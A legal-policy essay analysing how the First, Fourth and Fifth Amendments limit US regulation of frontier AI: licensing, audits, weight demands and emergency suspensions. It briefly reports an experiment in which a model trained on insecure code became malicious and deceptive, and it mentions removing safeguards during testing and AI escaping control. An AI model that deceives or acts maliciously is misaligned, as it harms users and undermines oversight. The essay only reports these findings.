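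If a rule restricts speech because of its topic or viewpoint, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most rules fail. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the hours when anyone may use a loudspeaker, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule that does not restrict speech at all usually needs only a rational basis.

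A test of whether a model can break into a computer network looks content-neutral, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen does not, because the examiner has to read the answer to grade it. Mark and Scher accept that some safety tests may face strict scrutiny, but they think a carefully written rule about biological weapons could still pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They doubt that every court would be as receptive to a rule based on the danger of an AI system escaping human control.

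*Holder* is a narrower precedent than supporters of regulation suggest. The ban it upheld covered people who worked with a listed terrorist group and left everyone free to speak independently in the group's favor. A developer who releases a model to the public is not working with terrorists, even if some terrorists download it.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government more. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The app had about 170 million American users, many of whom used it to speak. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, then used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, a reason unrelated to the content of any video. The justices did not require proof that China had already misused the data, and they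 gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

The government could use similar reasoning to defend a rule on models with dangerous hacking abilities, and after the break-in at Hugging Face it would have to rely less on prediction. But the Court stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app. An American laboratory would argue that Congress could protect the country in less drastic ways, such as requiring stronger safeguards.

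*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) helps developers when the government wants to change what a model says. Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed by its own standards. A state may not interfere with those choices to improve the balance of opinion. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a chatbot to avoid slurs or decline to endorse candidates. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the majority, asked whether the answer would change if a platform let an AI system decide which posts to remove.

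A rule with a good purpose can still fail if it targets the wrong activity. Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She said extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time when only the company has access. A court applying strict scrutiny could ask why Congress had burdened publication but not internal use.

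### A license to release a model

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because a censor can keep speech from ever reaching the public, whereas a speaker who is penalized afterward gets a hearing on words the public has already heard. Licensing also encourages self-censorship. In *Bernstein*, the judges cited a report in which encryption vendors said they had reason not to voice their complaints about the export rules.

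The Supreme Court does allow some licensing of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them, it required three safeguards:

- The board must decide within a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review a refusal promptly.
- The board, not the filmmaker, must go to court to stop the film and must prove its case.

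Later cases also require the law to set clear standards for refusing a license. Justices have disagreed about whether the licensing agency must always bring the suit, since a business with money at stake can usually sue for itself, as a frontier developer certainly could.

| | Encryption export rules in *Bernstein* | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Romney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Conflict with national security or foreign policy interests | A panel's score, with no fixed passing mark | A national security risk that the developer has not sufficiently mitigated |
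| Deadline | 90 days, but none if officials referred the case to the president | 60 days | 90 days, plus 90 for a second review |
| May the applicant publish or release while waiting? | No | No | Generally yes |

The encryption rules failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend it in court. The 2024 bill does better on delay and allows an appeal to the courts. But its panels could weigh an applicant's reputation, which is the kind of open-ended standard that courts reject when speech is at stake. The Romney bill is much safer from a First Amendment challenge. It lists the dangers that count, and its office acts as a censor only if it prohibits a model. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for argument, though published tests could narrow it.

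Court review would also have to be much faster than it was in ABC's case against the FCC. Congress could require a particular appeals court to prioritize challenges to an AI agency's refusals and set a deadline for filing them.

Mark and Scher think a content-neutral licensing system might not need the *Freedman* safeguards. In 2002, the Supreme Court excused Chicago's permits for large park events from those safeguards, but it still required adequate standards and effective court review. The government might also compare an AI license to a building permit. A newspaper needs one to build a printing plant, even though officials could abuse their power to grant it. The *Bernstein* panel rejected that comparison for encryption because a newspaper seldom builds a plant, while cryptographers needed officials' approval regularly. A frontier developer that needs a license for every new model is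 in the same position as the cryptographers.

### Is pre-approval a "kill switch" over speech?

In May 2026 the Cato Institute criticized a White House plan to approve advanced models before release. According to ThinkTankWeekly's third-party summary, *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech* (2026), Cato warned that the plan would invite censorship and the political retaliation that Londoño fears. The James Madison Institute adds that officials who control a model's release could demand sensible safety measures at first and speech restrictions later, much as Chinese officials already decide what AI products in China may say.

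The danger is real. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of ideological neutrality. The order covers purchases, where the government has wide freedom to choose, but an official who could block a model's release under similar standards would have far more influence over what the public reads.

Supporters of licensing reply that their rules target dangerous functions. Mark and Scher contrast a test for bioweapons instructions with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. An American agency does not need to examine what a model says about the president to check whether it can help build a weapon.

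The line is harder to draw in practice because training often has side effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and it became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Other research suggests that safety training can worsen a model's political slant. A developer that retrains a model to pass a weapons test might therefore unintentionally change its political answers. That would not make the test censorship, but it would give a court reason to ask whether a narrower safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous requests, would work as well.

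The supporters' reply is enough to avoid strict scrutiny in many cases. It doesn't answer Cato's complaint about discretion, because the majority and the dissenting judge in *Bernstein* agreed that the government's purpose is irrelevant to whether a licensing scheme is a prior restraint. An official who can refuse a permit for vague reasons can use that power to punish a speaker, even if the law doesn't mention speech. The 2024 bill has this flaw, and a published set of tests would largely fix it.

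A developer can sue an official who abuses his power, as Anthropic did when it accused the Pentagon of retaliation. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech, even indirectly. But the company has to prove the coercion.

### Could the government classify AI research?

A research paper has the strongest claim to protection because its purpose is to explain ideas to other people. Some safety advocates would still like to keep certain papers secret, especially those describing cheaper ways to train powerful models. The government can classify its own research and hold employees to promises of secrecy, but the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that its review of former security officials' books has led to years of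 disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech. Those officials agreed to the review when they took the job, while a professor or company researcher who has never worked with government secrets has made no such promise.

To stop such a person from publishing, the government would have to overcome the rule in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration had asked the courts to prevent newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, even though the papers were classified. In a concurring opinion that later courts have treated as the test, Justice Stewart wrote that a court could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

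The government did win such a case in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never had access to government files. A federal trial judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that a nuclear war could end all rights, including free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The decision supports classifying AI research, but it is only one trial judge's opinion, and it concerned a weapon whose effects were already well known.

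Mark and Scher, who favor classification, admit that courts would want hard evidence of the danger. In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The attack on Hugging Face gives the government more evidence, but of the danger of running a model, not of reading a paper. A paper on cheaper training would help someone build a dangerous system only after months of further work and heavy spending, so the harm would be hard to describe as direct and immediate. Working instructions for removing safeguards from a powerful, freely downloadable model would come closer to meeting Stewart's test.

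Enforcement would also be awkward. A trial over a leaked secret may reveal more of it, so prosecutors often leave such cases to internal discipline.

Voluntary secrecy raises no First Amendment problem and has worked before. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded physicists in the United States to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, so an agreement among a few of them might protect the most dangerous discoveries better than a classification law. University researchers, who build their careers on publishing, would be harder to persuade.

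### Making a company publish its safety plan

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, but the government has more freedom to require businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those potential costs. Under the ruling, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

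In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply this rule to a California law about pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion. The law required licensed clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion was a controversial subject.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, applied similar limits to laws regulating technology firms in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Those reports would have revealed a company's opinions on disputed political questions. In another case that year, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report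 the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services.

Opponents of frontier AI laws could use that second decision, since a safety report also contains opinions about risk. Experts may disagree, for example, with a prediction that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist. But the decision concerned a law that pushed companies to judge which lawful content might harm a child. A frontier developer would describe how it tests its own product for weapons and hacking abilities and how it protects the weights from theft. Those subjects are much closer to the court costs at issue in Zauderer than to a definition of hate speech.

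xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested how far a state can go. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. It argued that the law compelled speech and gave away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary and concerns training data, so it does not settle whether a state can compel reports on catastrophic risk, but it gives laws such as SB 53 an encouraging start.

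Requirements that put words in a chatbot's mouth raise a slightly different problem. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* objects that the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots, would require them to deliver government messages in every interaction. A short notice that the user is talking to a machine is factual and hard to dispute, so it would probably pass the *Zauderer* test. A notice that interrupted the conversation every few minutes might be unduly burdensome, and one that warned users about the chatbot's political bias would fail for the same reason as the rules in *X Corp.*

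## May the government inspect and audit private AI developers?

A published safety plan contains only what the developer chose to write. To learn whether the company follows the plan, or whether a model can do more than the company has admitted, officials need to see its records, equipment or the model itself. Opponents of AI regulation fear that officials would use this power to search private businesses at will and copy their most valuable secrets. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, so both limit what an audit law can require.

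People use the word "audit" for four different things:

- An agency demands documents, such as test results or security logs, which the company gathers and sends.
- Inspectors enter an office or data center and look for themselves.
- Government testers obtain the model's weights or code, so that they can run the model without the developer's help.
- The developer hires a private auditor, as the law requires, and the auditor reports what it finds.

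No court has ruled on whether the government may impose inspections or audits on a frontier AI developer, so predictions rest on analogies with cases about apartments, junkyards, motels and pesticides.

### When inspectors need a warrant

A warrant is a judge's permission to search. To get one, police investigating a crime must usually show probable cause, meaning good reason to think they will find evidence in a particular place. An administrative search checks whether a business is following the rules, and inspectors often have no reason to suspect the business they visit.

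The Supreme Court adapted the warrant requirement to regulatory inspections in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant but could get one without suspecting the tenant of anything. He only had to show that the inspection met reasonable standards for inspecting the area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit. In *See v. Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court gave similar protection to the owner of a locked warehouse who had turned away a fire inspector.

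The federal workplace safety law let inspectors enter almost any business without a warrant. An Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to admit one, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Constitution required a warrant if the owner didn't consent. The Court expected most businesses to consent. For the rest, an inspector could get a warrant by showing that he had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. A judge could issue the warrant without notifying the owner, so the visit could still be a surprise.

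A warrant requirement like this would put little burden on an AI agency. A plan to inspect, once a year, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be neutral enough to support a warrant. Officials would have far more trouble explaining to a judge why they had picked only the company that had annoyed the president. The warrant therefore offers some protection against the retaliation that free-market critics fear, and does so before the inspection, when protection is most useful. The protection is incomplete because the judge usually hears only the government's side.

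### The exception for closely regulated industries

Inspectors can do without a warrant in a few industries that the government has long supervised closely. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes officers entered Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard under a state inspection law and asked for his license and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They copied the identification numbers of several vehicles, found that some were stolen and arrested him. The Supreme Court upheld the search, six to three, because someone who enters a closely regulated business can expect less privacy there. It set three conditions for such inspections:

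- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will take place and limit their time, place and scope.

Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, complained that the majority had found pervasive regulation "in the barest of administrative schemes". He thought that if vehicle dismantling counted as closely regulated, so did most businesses in New York City.

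The Court moved toward his view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Operators who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the duty to show records on demand, 5–4, because the city punished operators without first giving them precompliance review, a chance to object before a neutral decision maker. This review need not slow officials much, since a hearing takes place only if the operator objects, and an officer can issue an administrative subpoena (a written demand for records) on the spot without probable cause.

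The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority answered that the Court had recognized only four such industries: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards (Constitutional Law Reporter, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). It said that running a hotel posed no comparable risk to the public, and that most of the rules hotels follow also apply to many other businesses. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a free-market legal group, welcomed the narrow reading but conceded that the line is hard to justify, since junkyards are not inherently dangerous either. States regulate junkyards largely because thieves can use them to get rid of stolen cars, and criminals also use hotels.

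### Could AI development count as closely regulated?

A frontier laboratory poses more danger than a hotel and is in that respect more like a gun dealer, and the government can cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a concrete example of the danger. Some laws also single out frontier developers, so they are no longer subject only to the ordinary law that applies to every company. The Court's list of closely regulated industries isn't closed in practice, since lower courts have added others such as commercial trucking.

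The history of regulation is much less helpful to the government, since the only statutes on frontier models are new state laws that mostly require disclosure. New York's rules for automobile junkyards were also recent in *Burger*, but the Court excused this because it saw those junkyards as a new branch of junk and secondhand dealing, which the state had regulated for many years. AI grew out of software, which has no comparable history of regulation.

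Congress could try to create the close regulation itself. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, with its four permits, would come much nearer to that than S. 2938, which sets no safety standards for inspectors to enforce. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on S. 2938, says the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory oversight, although the duty to provide information and the fines make it a regulatory scheme in practice. Developers can therefore expect less protection from surprise inspections if Congress regulates AI more heavily.

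Even a heavily regulated developer could argue that warrantless inspections are unnecessary. A company can't hide a data center with a hundred thousand chips in the time it takes to get a warrant, the way a junkyard owner can move a stolen engine overnight. It could delete logs or alter a model, but an order to preserve evidence addresses that risk more directly than a surprise inspection would. In an emergency, such as a model attacking a hospital's network, a separate exception already allows officers to enter without a warrant.

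A careful drafter would therefore assume that AI is not closely regulated. The statute would require consent or an administrative warrant before inspectors entered a building, say how the agency chooses whom to inspect, and list what inspectors may look at and copy. It should also keep inspections separate from criminal investigations. *Burger* lets an inspector report crimes he happens to discover, but prosecutors who want to use an inspection mainly to build a case need an ordinary warrant. This separation matters for a bill like the 2024 model bill, which includes long prison sentences.

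### Demands for records

An agency that requests records without entering the premises faces a looser standard. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said such demands are lawful if the agency has authority for the inquiry, describes what it wants clearly enough, and asks for reasonably relevant material. The agency does not need to suspect wrongdoing and may ask simply to confirm that a company is obeying the law. A company also can't refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

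Under this standard, an AI agency could probably obtain safety test results, incident logs, security policies and records of how much computing power a training run used. A demand for every message employees had written about safety would be easier to resist as too broad.

The company's main protection is procedural. A subpoena normally does not enforce itself, so if the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company can object there before it pays any penalty. Under *Patel*, the Constitution requires some opportunity of this kind. Rory Little explains in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the ruling covers most government inspection programs, not just hotel registers.

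Developers have less protection for records that other companies keep about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's own records of his account. By analogy, an agency could ask a cloud company how many chips a developer had rented and for how long, and the developer might have no constitutional ground to object. But a model stored on rented servers is closer to the contents of a rented storage unit, which remain private even though someone else owns the building.

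### Secrets as property

A company that loses on Fourth Amendment grounds may still argue that officials are taking its property. A trade secret is information that its owner has worked to keep hidden and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. Weights fit this definition well. The company can copy or move them like any file, and they lose much of their value if a rival gets them.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency costly research on the safety of its pesticides in order to register them for sale. The agency could use that research to judge competitors' applications and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what the law had promised when it handed the research over:

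| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose much of it | No |

On this view, a company that knows the terms and still chooses to sell a dangerous product has accepted a bargain. The rule favors the government as long as Congress writes the terms first.

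*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a government can still demand too much information for what it offers in return. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if that could serve public health. The companies already gave federal officials a combined list, which those officials kept secret. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down because publication could destroy the value of the recipes and the state had offered little in return. The judges did not agree on their reasoning, so the case is more a warning to drafters than a precise rule.

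xAI relied on this branch of law when it challenged California's statute on training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates the company's two theories. One is that the state has appropriated the secret outright, an argument that he believes nobody has ever won for a trade secret. The other asks a court to weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested. xAI's complaint about expectations has most force for older models, since the statute reaches back to systems released since 2022. But Hattingh points out that there was no tradition of keeping summaries of training data secret, because the industry was too new to have traditions.

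Judge Bernal did not need to settle much of this when he refused to block the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not said what was distinctive about its own. On November 18, a Ninth Circuit panel seemed skeptical of xAI's appeal, Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

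A developer defending its weights would not have xAI's trouble identifying the secret, because it could point to a particular file, but it would have difficulty showing damage. A government tester who keeps the file confidential leaves the company's competitive position unchanged, while the public disclosure that California requires permanently ends a secret. Hattingh himself lists disclosure to regulators alone as a less harmful way to serve some of the same public interest.

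### Forced access to property

A more recent decision, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), gives property owners a stronger argument. California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a taking because it took away the owners' right to keep people out, even though the organizers came only part of the time and the farms kept their land.

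Read alone, that holding would threaten every inspection law in the country, so Chief Justice Roberts limited it. A search that complies with the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, because owners never had a right to exclude officials conducting a lawful search. The government may also require access as a condition of a permit or license if the inspection is related and proportionate to the risk. Roberts expected ordinary health and safety inspections to meet that test easily.

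*Cedar Point* was about land, and no court has decided whether copying a model is the same kind of invasion. The developer would argue that it is, since *Monsanto* described the right to exclude others as central to owning a trade secret. The government would answer that the developer still has its weights and can still sell access to them.

The exception for permits may cover less than supporters of AI testing hope. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and defended this as a condition of entering the raisin market. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government, and it distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that raisins are not dangerous pesticides but "a healthy snack". A frontier model that can break into computer networks is easier to compare to the pesticide. Congress would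 strengthen that comparison by including evidence of the danger in the statute and limiting the government's access to what it needs to test for that danger.

### Auditors whom the developer hires

Of the four kinds of audit, the private one raises the fewest constitutional problems for the developer. The developer chooses the auditor, agrees in a contract on how to protect its secrets, and can replace a firm that behaves badly. The FRONTIER Act uses this arrangement for its yearly compliance audit and forbids the developer and auditor from having any financial interest in each other apart from the fee.

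The Fourth Amendment could still apply if the government left inspections to private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal rules. An auditor that had to follow an agency's instructions about what to open, and pass on whatever it found, would probably count as the government's agent too. An auditor that gives only an overall opinion on the company's compliance is closer to the accountants who check the books of public companies. But this kind of auditor is less independent, because its income depends on the company it is judging. Letting an auditor decide whether a model reaches the market would raise a separate question about delegating public power.

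### A demand for weights under S. 2938

Suppose Congress passes S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and a company finishes training a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The Energy Department asks for the model's weights, training code and training data to find out whether the model could help attack the power grid.

The bill clearly authorizes the department to request all three, as long as they are "necessary to carry out the program". But the predictions in the table differ by item, and all of them are made by analogy.

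| Demand | Would it probably stand? | What would help it survive |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results and security records | Yes | A chance to object before fines begin |
| Weights and the software needed to run them | Probably, if Congress adds safeguards | The same, plus secure handling and limits on use |
| Code used for training | Less certain | A reason the test needs it, and review at the developer's office |
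| All of the training data | Doubtful | A description, or samples on relevant subjects |
| Entry to the data center | No, without consent or a warrant | A clause on administrative warrants |

The weights are relevant to the test because a tester who holds them can remove the model's safeguards, as someone who stole them could, and see what the model does without them. Ordinary customer access shows only what the model does with its safeguards on. Training code adds less, because a tester can run a finished model without knowing how the company made it. The code might help explain a hidden behavior, so a narrower request for it after a worrying result would be easier to defend than a routine demand at the start. A complete set of training data would be enormous, and much of it could belong to other people or contain their personal information.

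The bill's most obvious defect under *Patel* is that it doesn't let a developer object before the fine of at least $1 million a day begins. The government could reply that it would have to sue to collect the money, so the company would get a hearing before it paid. But a 60-day dispute would still put at least $60 million at risk, which a large laboratory might accept but a newcomer might not. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties may not be so heavy that they frighten a company out of going to court.

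The ban on deployment adds to the pressure, because a developer that objects could lose months of sales even if a judge eventually upheld the objection. Congress could reduce this pressure by suspending the fines during a good-faith challenge and giving a court perhaps ten days to rule on it. The release could wait those ten days, which is a modest burden on the company and prevents a possibly dangerous model from being released just because its developer had filed an objection. Meanwhile, the department could order the company to preserve an unaltered copy of the model.

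A takings claim would depend heavily on details the bill omits. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime, but in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court said that this criminal statute does not guarantee confidentiality to a company that submits data. An express promise in S. 2938 would therefore protect a developer much better. The bill contains no such promise and no rule against sharing the weights with other departments. After Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, a developer could reasonably worry that the government would take a copy supplied for safety testing and use it for military work on terms the developer had refused. Such use would give the developer a far better claim for compensation than testing alone would.

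The bill also covers developers that don't sell their models. It applies to anyone who owns an advanced system for use in commerce or takes steps to begin training one, and it fines developers for withholding materials whether or not they release a model. A developer that had decided not to sell its model could argue that it never accepted the bargain on which *Monsanto* and the exception in *Cedar Point* depend. Congress could respond by making disclosure a condition of registering to train a model, or by requiring only developers that intend to deploy a model to hand over its weights. The second option would be easier to defend in court but would miss dangerous models that companies use only internally.

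The practical danger of giving the government a model's weights is theft, and the Constitution offers the developer little protection against it. If carelessness at a national laboratory let spies steal the weights, the company might recover nothing, because the Takings Clause generally covers only what the government takes on purpose. It would be safer to leave the weights with the developer. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for authors who were suing it examine its training data at its own offices, on a secured computer without an internet connection. Government testers could work in a similar room, with enough chips to run the model and the right to change its safeguards, and leave with their results but no copy of the weights.

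S. 2938 calls for classified testing, which complicates this solution because the developer's staff may not have clearance to watch. Congress could let the department bring its classified questions into a sealed part of the developer's site, or let it use its own laboratory and require a record of everyone who accessed the weights. The statute would also need to set a date for deleting any copy that left the site. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not require the department to delete or return the weights it had collected by then.

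## May the government halt a model or destroy hardware, and must it pay?

A government test leaves the developer with its own copy of the model and a business to run. In an emergency, officials might order a company to switch off a model that people are using, or seize or destroy its weights or chips. The Fifth Amendment restricts all of these acts. The government may not deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing, and it may not take private property for public use without just compensation. These duties are separate, so the government may still owe the owner money even if officials were right to act before a hearing.

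No court has decided how either duty applies to halting, seizing or destroying a frontier model, so lawyers have to reason from cases about spoiled poultry, coal mines, cedar trees and oil depots.

### When a hearing can wait

The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file. He could answer their findings in writing beforehand, but he could argue his case in person only after the payments stopped. If he won, he would receive back payments. The Supreme Court held that this satisfied due process, after weighing how much Eldridge stood to lose, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would avoid, and how much the better procedure would burden the government and the public.

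A developer can't count on anything like back payments. Customers who switch to a competitor during a suspension may never return, which is a reason to hear the company before suspending its model. If the model is doing damage by the hour, the public's interest favors acting before a hearing. Much then depends on how likely officials are to be wrong. An official who has logs of a model breaking into a hospital's network is probably right about the basic facts. An official who has only heard from a competitor that a model's safeguards are weak may be wrong, and an hour's call with the developer might settle the question.

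Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the 2024 model bill gave rejected companies too many appeals. Criminal courts give defendants repeated chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person, but he thinks the worst mistake with dangerous AI is letting a model through. He would rather set less stringent requirements and allow fewer attempts.

*Mathews* supports part of this argument, because a grave public danger can justify acting before a hearing. But it gives little reason to deny the company a hearing afterwards. If the model stays off until the hearing ends, the hearing adds almost no danger and may correct an expensive error.

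### Suspending a model

The best precedent for an emergency suspension concerns strip mining. Under a 1977 federal law, an inspector who finds a violation that creates an imminent danger to the public must order an immediate halt to the mining responsible. The law also covers violations that can reasonably be expected to cause "significant imminent environmental harm" (*Shawnee Coal Co. v. Andrus*). Coal companies objected that they had no chance to contest an order before it took effect, but the Supreme Court upheld the orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

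The law let the companies ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A lower court that upheld the same orders noted that a public hearing had to follow within 30 days, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus*. The Supreme Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong and asked only whether the procedure could correct their mistakes.

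An AI statute modeled on this law would require a finding about a particular model. A general belief that frontier AI is dangerous would not justify an order, just as a general belief that strip mining is dangerous would not. The developer would get the reasons for the order immediately and a hearing within days or weeks, and the order would lapse if the government did not hold the hearing.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic fell well short of this. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and, according to the company's statement, gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The lawyer Marcus Burnside predicted that a due process challenge was almost certain, but the controls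 ended after 18 days, too soon for a court to resolve one.

The government's best defense would have been urgency, since someone might have exploited the jailbreak over the weekend. That could excuse acting before a hearing, but not withholding the reasons, because a company cannot correct a mistake that nobody has described to it.

Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder but still possible. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. A court could require the same for an AI developer without making the government disclose classified evidence.

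According to The Next Web, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of a system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors. A model may have that capability for years without any sign that it is about to cause such harm, so an order would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if it also identified an imminent danger.

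Refusing to let a company release a new model requires less process than shutting down an existing one. Due process protects interests a person already has, and a developer whose model has millions of paying users has more to lose than one that never had permission to sell. Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about licensing negligible. The explanation, second review and appeal in the Romney bill are probably enough for an unreleased model, although everyone who reviews the decision works in the department that made it.

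### Payment for a suspension

A suspension restricts what a company may do with its property but leaves the property in its hands. Courts usually judge such restrictions by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city's landmarks law had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The Supreme Court considered the economic effect on the owners, how far the law upset the expectations behind their investment, and the character of the government's action. The owners lost, partly because they could keep running the station as before. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of the "character" factor "often mysterious".

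The owner has a much stronger claim to compensation if the property has no valuable use left. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and South Carolina later banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a government must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

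This rule may not help an AI company, because models and chips are not land. Justice Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. Judges have disagreed about whether the rule for total losses covers trade secrets. Musser explains that in the Massachusetts tobacco case, one judge in the majority applied it to secret recipes, while the other would have confined it to land.

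A temporary halt rarely counts as a total loss. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a regional agency stopped construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. The owners argued that the agency had to pay because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. It applied the *Penn Central* test instead, but warned that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

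Two older cases help the government even more. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas for about $10,000, and a statewide ban on alcohol cut its value to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing for forbidding a use that its legislature considered harmful. In 1942 the federal government closed most American gold mines for almost three years so that miners would move to copper and other metals the military needed. The Court denied payment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had never taken possession of the mines or used them.

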